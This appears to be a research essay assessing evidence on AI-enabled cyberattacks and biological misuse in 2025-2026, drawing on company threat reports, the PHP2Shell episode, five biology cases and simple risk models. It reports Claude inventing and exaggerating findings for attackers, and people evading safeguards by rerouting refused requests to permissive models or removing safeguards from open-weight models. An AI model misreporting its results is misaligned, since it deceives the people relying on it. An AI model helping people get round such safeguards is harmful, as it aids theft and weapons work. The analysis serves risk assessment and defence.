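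OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold" for cyber. This is a stronger claim than the companies made about biology in 2025, when they activated safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous ability. Here OpenAI has concluded that the ability exists, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that conclusion. Inability is therefore no longer a good general explanation for why attackers have not used this model to break into protected networks. The model's safeguards or the short time since its release could explain it instead.

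Restrictions on the newest models do not cover everything an attacker might use. RAND's follow-up used models that anyone could buy, and they were good enough for passive targets. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Chinese model whose weights became public in November matched Anthropic's leading model from June on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

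If that gap persists, a downloadable model could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, and its users could remove any safeguards.

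## What attackers are known to have done with AI

AI agents can now break into some protected networks in tests. AI companies and security firms have described many real AI-enabled attacks from 2025 and 2026, which show how much of that ability criminals and spies have used. For biology, the only detailed cases involve working scientists whose purpose is unclear.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

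In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, in which the group stole data.

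Based on the volume and speed of requests, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, a person spent two to ten minutes checking the results after Claude had worked for one to four hours. These figures show how much labour the group saved, but not whether it could have carried out the attacks without Claude. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, and a well-resourced state team could probably have done the same work with more people.

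Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The leading models of 2025 could therefore carry out intrusions, but not reliably enough to work unsupervised.

### Later cases

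Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These are five of the main cyber cases.

| Attacker | What AI did | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group, probably linked to the state | Ran much of the operation through automated workflows | Took email from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
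| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Did nearly all the work in one breach | Took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company, and over a terabyte from another firm |
| Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates | Searched for new software flaws and helped with intrusions | Targeted about 50 organisations and stole personal data on students and citizens |
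| Russian-speaking extortionist | Attacked many targets in parallel, partly unsupervised | Took 26 gigabytes from one victim, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days |
| One French-speaking political activist | Managed groups of agents throughout the campaign | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

Outside researchers have found similar operations. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an attacker who used Claude Code and another agent tool to exploit a known flaw, with more than 900 confirmed successes. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), from the security firm Hunt.io, describes a campaign against government and financial systems in four countries. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, found a financially motivated group using agents to attack web servers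 in Brazil, Canada, Vietnam and elsewhere. The *Server Software Component* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker gave tasks to Claude Code.

Anthropic chose these cases for its threat report because they were the most notable, so they are not a representative sample. In a separate study published in June 2026, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, selecting only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The share among all attackers who use AI could be quite different.

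The harm in all these cases was theft, extortion, spying or loss of privacy. Of the five in the table, the case involving the ShinyHunters affiliates came closest to physical effects. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports the claim but does not say that they used this control.

### Attacks that used AI and attacks that needed it

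Unlike an uplift study, a real attack has no control group. Investigators can find evidence that an attacker used a model, but they have to judge what the attacker would have managed without it.

The case that attackers needed AI is weakest for the state-linked groups, which already had skilled people and money. It is strongest for the political activist, who worked alone, attacked 42 organisations and built a searchable database of tens of millions of stolen records. Anthropic thinks campaigns on this scale would previously have required a team.

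Much of that gain may come from attacking more targets. If the activist could have attacked only five targets by hand, with the same one-in-three success rate, they would have broken into one or two instead of 14. AI could therefore have produced the difference without improving any single attack. But it probably added some skill too, since the activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw, which worked against at least four websites.

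Anthropic's own summary is that the attacks were "familiar" and that their economics had changed. Most began with stolen passwords, unpatched devices, deceptive messages or other well-known weaknesses. For a criminal who wants money, an attack is worth trying if

*p × V > C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the payoff and *C* is the cost of trying. A 2% chance of extorting $20,000 is worth $400. That would not justify $1,000 of a skilled person's time, but it would justify $50 of an agent's. AI therefore makes many small targets worth attacking without making any target more valuable. This would lead to more attacks of ordinary severity, which is roughly what the reports describe.

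Attacks in which AI acted more autonomously were not always more harmful. According to Anthropic, a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. The public record contains good evidence that AI increased the number and speed of attacks, some evidence that it let individuals do the work of teams, and no case in which it enabled a new kind of damage.

### More known flaws, but few exploited

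Attackers appear to be using AI to exploit software flaws more slowly than researchers are using it to find them. If attackers were keeping pace, the number of exploited flaws should be rising about as quickly as the number of known ones. Recorded flaws passed 100,000 in 2026 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), but by late July attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI, according to research by the security firm VulnCheck (described in Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

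A low share is less reassuring than it sounds. If the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 and the share stays at 1%, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 500 to 1,000. Actual growth seems to have been slower. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third:

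*1.37 ÷ 2.05 ≈ 0.67*

*Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 67% higher than the 2025 total. The two growth figures differ partly because they come from different lists.

Even the ratio of exploited to published flaws is doubtful. The published total has grown partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which has nothing to do with attackers. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such data, does not include this ratio.

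A low share of exploited flaws is also weak evidence about attackers' ability. Even before AI could find flaws, attackers exploited only a small fraction of the known ones, because they need just one way in and many flaws are useless to them. Hinton reports that Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one. Finding a flaw is also easier than building a dependable attack on it. Poireault cites a VulnCheck researcher who thinks AI has so far helped people more with finding flaws than with exploiting them.

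Google's researchers attribute this year's rise in exploitation to fast attacks on known flaws rather than to a surge in attacks on unreported ones. They suggest that attackers may use AI to work out from a published fix what it repaired. If so, defenders who use AI to find and fix more flaws also give attackers more fixes to study, and the benefit to defenders depends on how quickly people install those fixes.

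### The PHP flaws of October 2026

One episode came close to a public test of whether attackers could exploit AI-discovered flaws on a large scale. In October 2026, the PHP Foundation released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites use. The flaws are together known as PHP2Shell.

Amazon found attempts to exploit PHP2Shell from 17 October, days before the news broke. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency. On 23 October, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) reported that most published attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Inability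 looked like a good explanation at that point, because many people were trying, some perhaps with AI, and nobody was known to have succeeded.

Successful attacks then came to light. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese campaign that took full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. The attacker had built a custom version of the attack for one manufacturer's firewalls and combined it with a second flaw. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that the attacker had selected 240 targets, which means it succeeded against about one in ten.

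By 29 October another security firm, GreyNoise, had seen at least six successful uses of the flaws, according to Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers also accessed passwords and login secrets at a European government body, with signs that they had used AI agents. But there was no wave of break-ins across the web, and SC Media UK's headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, was still accurate at the end of the month. In early December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

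The difficulty of these particular flaws explains this outcome better than general inability does, since at least one group could exploit them and did. In July, attackers were exploiting a flaw in WordPress, the website software, on a mass scale less than 48 hours after its fix was published, according to ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild*, which draws on the company's network of decoy systems. That finding holds whether or not the attackers used AI. The WordPress flaw was easy to use, and most attackers could not move that quickly on these harder ones. Defenders also had time to install the PHP fixes or disconnect their systems, as banks in Japan did, though nobody has measured how many attacks this prevented.

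AI's part in the successful campaign is uncertain. Dream found Claude Code installed on the attacker's systems, along with an AI hacking platform set up to use Chinese models. The style of the attacker's code also suggested that a model had helped write it. Dream calls this "some evidence". The attacker probably used AI, but a skilled espionage group might have succeeded without it.

### Five biological research cases

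There is no comparable list of biological attacks, but Anthropic has published five cases of scientists using Claude for work that could support biological weapons. According to The New York Times, the company withheld names, countries and technical details, partly because it was unsure what the researchers intended. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

| Case | What the user wanted | What the safeguards did |
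|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help with a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked every related exchange that Anthropic found at first; the work later continued with editing help from Claude |
| 2 | Weeks of help planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models, so the researcher used weak ones |
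| 3 | A complete grant application on how certain viruses disable immune defences | Did not block it; Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
| 4 | A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones, mainly for medicines | Largely did not intervene, by design |
| 5 | Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Largely did not intervene, by design |

Anthropic banned the accounts behind these cases as it found them, with mixed results. In the first case, the user was a customer of an unauthorised platform that resold access to Claude to dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The platform also rerouted requests that Claude refused to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic's safeguards may therefore have affected which model the researchers used more than what they could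 do.

The second case is the best evidence for inability. Anthropic judged that the two weak models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, because they could not do expert-level biology. Yet the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks, so presumably found the help useful. The third case involved a much stronger model. Writing a research proposal in an hour saves an expert significant time, but nearly all of the project's work comes afterwards, in the laboratory.

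These people were working scientists, unlike the novices in most uplift studies, and some of them probably had access to dangerous samples and secure laboratories. They wanted AI to speed up their research, so these cases provide little evidence about whether a model could make an untrained person capable of an attack. Anthropic takes them as evidence that researchers connected to certain states want its models enough to evade its controls, not that Claude is bringing biological attacks closer.

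### Why research and weapons work look alike

An experiment that identifies which changes make a virus spread can help people recognise a dangerous natural strain early. Someone else could use the same result to decide which changes to make. The proposal in the third case was to weaken a virus by removing a gene, but knowing what the gene does is equally useful to someone who wants to keep or strengthen its effect. The models and filters have to infer the purpose from the request.

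Even the person making the request may not know its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An open statement of harmful intent is therefore a sign of an unsophisticated attacker, and its absence proves little. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of some toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. The researcher could have been concealing weapons work, but scientists also keep unpublished results vague for ordinary reasons.

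Suppose that one in 10,000 scientists doing such research wants to make a weapon, and that a review flags 90% of these people and only 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 scientists, the review would flag about 100 innocent people and, on average, 0.9 guilty ones. The chance that a flagged scientist wants a weapon would be

*0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%*

The figures are invented, but they show why even a good filter mostly catches legitimate scientists when real attackers are rare. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, where most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science. The company concludes that filters cannot tell attackers from legitimate scientists by content alone, and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

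### How the other explanations fit

Safeguards on the public models did not prevent serious cyber misuse, and attackers got extensive help from Claude before Anthropic detected and banned them. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos models, in the period its report covers. Safeguards and restricted access may have kept attackers away, but these models had also been available for a much shorter time. The case of the Russian-speaking extortionist is more direct evidence that at least one criminal wanted a stronger model and could not get it. This attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed.

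The main reason cybercriminals have not used AI for anything more destructive is probably that familiar methods still work. Criminals can break in with stolen passwords or through unpatched systems, and they can make money from stolen data. Attacking a power grid might earn them nothing and would bring a much stronger response from governments. This restraint depends on their wanting money, so it offers no protection against someone who wants destruction.

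Delay is a weaker explanation for the absence of AI-enabled attacks on known flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports that about 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure. That figure covers only the flaws that attackers did exploit, but it shows that they rarely need months to prepare. Delay is more plausible for the newest models. RAND showed only in June that commercially available agents solved challenges that people using chatbots could not, and attackers may need time to build such agents into larger operations.

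Defenders' use of AI also matters, but there is little evidence about its effect. Dream says it found the PHP campaign with an AI research system that it sells. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 espionage campaign. Both examples concern finding an attack after it had begun, so they don't show how many attacks AI-assisted defence prevented.

### What investigators cannot see

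Investigators often learn about AI-assisted attacks because the attackers were careless. The DFIR Report and Hunt.io both found campaigns through servers the attackers left exposed. A more careful group might use AI just as heavily and never appear in such reports.

Official lists are incomplete too. In November 2026, attackers began exploiting flaws in OpenEMR, a free system for medical records, within 24 hours of the flaws being registered. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days, yet the US government's list of exploited flaws included none of the flaws involved. The decoys could record an attack, but usually not whether the attacker had used an AI model.

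AI companies can see more of how attackers use AI, but only on their own services. Anthropic could see how attackers used Claude but had to infer what they did with other models. Anthropic also publishes unusually detailed reports, so Claude may be more prominent in the public record than in actual attacks. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (Hunt.io, 2026) describes a second campaign that built commercial AI models into its operations. Both the PHP campaign and the four-country campaign involved Chinese models alongside Claude Code.

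The largest gap in what is known concerns openly released models. When someone downloads one and runs it on private computers, companies have no account to ban and no conversations to review. The developer cannot tell whether anyone has removed the model's safeguards or what they asked it afterwards. A researcher who used a downloaded model to plan a biology experiment would not have appeared among Anthropic's five cases.

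This gap affects the count of ordinary attacks much more than the absence of catastrophic ones, because people would notice a catastrophic attack whichever model the attacker had used.

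## How far the record and the trials should change an estimate of risk

The number of catastrophic attacks expected without AI determines how much we can infer about AI from their absence. If that number is close to zero, a few years without an attack were likely whatever the models could do.

### What the absence of attacks implies by itself

Suppose that attacks arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of none in *t* years is then

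*P(no attack) = e^(−rt)*

Kipping (2021), in *Black Swans in Astronomical Data*, uses the same formula for rare anomalies and points out that quiet spells much longer than the average gap between events (1/*r*) are improbable. Much shorter ones are unremarkable.

For biological attacks, the rate has to come from history. Mouton and colleagues' 2024 RAND report cites the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about 0.017%. The report gives 0.0001%, apparently a slip in converting the fraction 0.00017 to a percentage. The 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, about nine in total, and the median was zero.

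START, the research consortium that maintains the database, compiles it largely from news reports, so it may omit plots that the police stopped quietly or that the plotters gave up. Righetti gives the example of one toxin with about eight public incidents in the United States this century. Some specialists he spoke to estimate that more than ten people a year intend to use it. This gap matters less for attacks that kill many people, because those would make the news.

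None of the 36 attacks can have killed 100 people. If attacks that deadly had happened more often than about once every 17 years (0.06 a year), the chance of seeing none in 50 years would have been below 5%. The true rate could be anywhere below once every 17 years.

This example uses an assumed rate of 0.02 mass-casualty attacks a year without AI, or one every 50 years. It covers three years, slightly less than the time chatbots have been in wide use, because the earliest models were weak.

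| Effect of AI on the rate | Expected attacks per year | Chance of no attack in three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 94% |
| Doubles it | 0.04 | 89% |
| Multiplies it by five | 0.10 | 74% |

The chance of three years without an attack is 94% if AI has no effect on the risk and 74% if AI raises it fivefold, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of "no effect" at 56%. If the alternative is that AI doubles the risk, the ratio is only 1.06 to 1.

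Even this small shift favours good safeguards or a lack of willing attackers as much as it favours inability.

If AI multiplies the rate by *k*, the ratio in favour of "no effect" is

*e^((k − 1)rt)*

The record would have to cover about 37 years without an attack to give a ratio of 20 to 1 against a fivefold increase. If models became useful to attackers only in mid-2025, only about 18 months count so far, and the ratio falls to 1.13 to 1. The record is better evidence against very large effects. If AI had made attacks fifty times as frequent for all three years, the chance of seeing none would have been about 5%, which gives a ratio of 19 to 1.

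The result also depends on the assumed rate.

| Mass-casualty attacks per year without AI | Chance of none in three years, no effect | Chance of none in three years, fivefold increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 99.6% | 97.8% | 1.02 |
| 0.02 | 94% | 74% | 1.3 |
| 0.06 | 84% | 41% | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 5% | 11 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.00003% | about 160,000 |

The lowest rate is Righetti's estimate for epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. Three years without an attack are good evidence only if the rate is about 0.2 a year or more. History rules such rates out, because 0.2 a year would have meant about ten mass-casualty biological attacks in the past 50 years. So for any rate that fits the past, the recent record is weak evidence about AI.

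### The assumption that attacks are random

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, made the same assumption about terrorism in general. In one simple version of their model, the chance of at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 was about 18% over the four decades from 1968. They could estimate the chance of such a rare event because they had data on 13,274 deadly attacks, enough to see how quickly attacks become less common as the death toll rises. The record of biological terrorism, with 36 attacks and about nine deaths, is too small to show this pattern.

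An *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013) introducing the published version noted that other statisticians had questioned whether terrorist events are independent and follow a fixed distribution. Righetti gives reason for doubt, noting that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s and that publicity may inspire imitators.

Clustering would make years without an attack even less informative. If mass-casualty attacks tended to come in pairs, the same yearly average would mean half as many separate episodes. In the worked example, the chance of three years without an attack would be 97% if AI had no effect and 86% if AI raised the rate fivefold, so the ratio between them would drop from 1.3 to 1.13.

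### Why frequent attacks are more informative

Cyberattacks are common enough to count. Random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so if a type of attack happens about 100 times a year, the yearly count will usually vary by about ten. A fivefold increase would be unmistakable within months, and a 30% increase would probably be visible within a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024. Chance alone would change that total by about 0.1%.

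But a rise in complaints does not show that AI caused it, because more people may be reporting crimes, or criminals may have found a profitable new fraud that has nothing to do with AI. The damage is also much less certain than the number of complaints. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses, while one estimate puts worldwide damage at $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues could use numbers like these to roughly calculate how much harm AI might add in cyber. When they tried the same method on biology, they found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold.

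Catastrophic cyberattacks are also rare, and we can learn as little from their absence as from the absence of catastrophic biological attacks. Extrapolating from small attacks to large ones, as Clauset and Woodard did for terrorism, would work only if the same kinds of people carried out both, and a thief who starts using AI does not become more likely to black out a city.

### What the laboratory trial adds

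An experiment doesn't have to wait for attacks. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, four of the 77 novices with mid-2025 models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. If *p* is the true success rate without AI and *k* is the factor by which AI multiplies it, the probability of that result is proportional to

*p⁵(1 − p)⁷¹ × (kp)⁴(1 − kp)⁷³*

The first part covers the internet-only group, and the second part covers the group with models. For each value of *k*, one can choose the *p* that best fits both groups and then compare the probabilities.

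| Hypothesis compared with "no effect" | Ratio from three quiet years | Ratio from the laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the rate | 1.06 | 2.6 |
| AI multiplies the rate by five | 1.3 | 39 |

The eight-week laboratory trial supplied far stronger evidence against a fivefold effect than three years without an attack did. But the trial measured how often novices complete three harmless tasks, while the three-year record concerns how often attacks happen. Using the trial to estimate the risk of an attack therefore requires a judgment about how closely the two rates are connected.

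Parry, Williams and colleagues report such judgements in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast across all 77 was that 27% of novices with models would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16%.

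The institute also asked the forecasters for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, meaning one that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

This change is modest for such a large surprise, and small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results, so some of the agreement may have come from people moving towards the group.

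The forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak in 2028 under different results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. If only 5% of people with models succeeded again, their median estimate was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded, compared with 5% of those without models, it was 0.7%, and if 50% succeeded, it was 1.3%. They therefore thought a fivefold gain in the laboratory implied a little more than twice the risk. Even at 0.7%, an outbreak in 2028 would be very unlikely, so another year without one could not show whether they were right.

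Part of the reason for the weaker response is that the survey's definition of "human-caused" includes accidents, such as leaks from legitimate laboratories. A novice's chatbot does little to change that risk. Suppose that 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3% come from sources that novice uplift does not affect, and that the other 0.1 points rise in proportion to novices' success. Then

*fivefold uplift: 0.2% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.7%*

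*tenfold uplift: 0.2% + 10 × 0.1% = 1.2%*

These figures are close to the forecasters' 0.7% and 1.3%. The survey had no question about such a split, and the unaffected part might include attacks by states and trained biologists as well as accidents. But if the split is roughly right, the forecasts imply that a fivefold gain for novices would make attacks by novices about five times as likely.

The forecasters did not expect a gain of that size soon. They predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the November reanalysis found that the older models' mistakes had spoiled many attempts at the cloning task, so some forecasters might now predict higher rates.

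Forecasters can give low estimates of risk even if they believe that models could help attackers. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports an earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several specified abilities. The estimate fell to 0.4% if those models also had safeguards and screening of DNA orders was compulsory. One of the abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected this after 2030, but the researchers then found that models could already do it.

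### From a laboratory result to the risk of an attack

For a biological attack to happen, somebody must want to carry it out and then get through a series of steps:

*attacks per year = people with the intent × share who attempt it × share who acquire what they need × share who produce the weapon × share who can use it × share who escape detection*

Each share is of the people who completed all the earlier steps. The numbers below are invented to show how a gain at one step affects the overall result.

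| Step | Without AI | AI helps only with production | AI also affects attempts and acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the intent | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attempt it | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Acquire what they need | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Produce the weapon | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Can use it | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Escape detection | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

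If AI makes production five times as likely to succeed and changes nothing else, attacks become five times as frequent. This holds only if every attacker gains as much as the people in the trial and does equally well at the other steps.

AI would help some attackers more than others. In Righetti's model, about 70% of the baseline risk of an attack comes from people with PhDs in laboratory biology, because they are the most likely to succeed and, he assumes, to try. He then imagines an AI system that raises science graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% and also helps with planning. He assumes that it only doubles the PhDs' success rate, and that everyone else becomes twice as likely to try.

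| Group | Share of baseline risk | Laboratory success multiplied by | Willingness multiplied by | New risk, where the old total is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-biology PhDs | 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Science graduates | 0.2 | 11 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Everyone else | 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 7.8 |

This rough calculation uses his rounded figures. In his full simulation, the annual chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, even though the number of capable people grows elevenfold. Without the assumption about willingness, the total in the table would be 4.6. If only the science graduates' laboratory success changed, the total would be 3. His ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and from 0.15% to nearly 13% after it.

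People who need AI to get through the laboratory stage may also be worse at the other steps of an attack. Righetti points out that someone who succeeds in the laboratory without help is probably unusually able or persistent, and so more likely to manage the other steps. Suppose 5% of novices can produce a weapon unaided, and half of those could complete the attack. Suppose also that AI raises the 5% to 25%, but only a tenth of the additional people could complete the attack. The share of novices who succeed overall then rises from 2.5% to 4.5%, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success produces a 1.8-fold increase in risk.

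Other effects could make risk rise by more than the uplift measured in the trials. A model might help with planning and purchasing, and better odds may persuade more people to try. Righetti contrasts someone who expects a year of work for a 1% chance of success with someone who expects three months of work for a 20% chance.

Speed may matter as much as the odds of success, because most would-be attackers give up. Righetti estimates that of those willing to spend a month on such a project, about 32% would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. If AI cut a year's work to three months, four times as many people would last long enough to finish, even if it didn't improve their skill.

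Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate these effects separately for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modeled nine different attacks and asked how AI would change the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. They advise against using their exact numbers, but no single factor accounted for most of the increase in risk across the nine models. When nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the attacks, they disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about the chances of success. Uplift trials measure the chances of success, so they mainly inform the part of the calculation on which these experts already agreed most.
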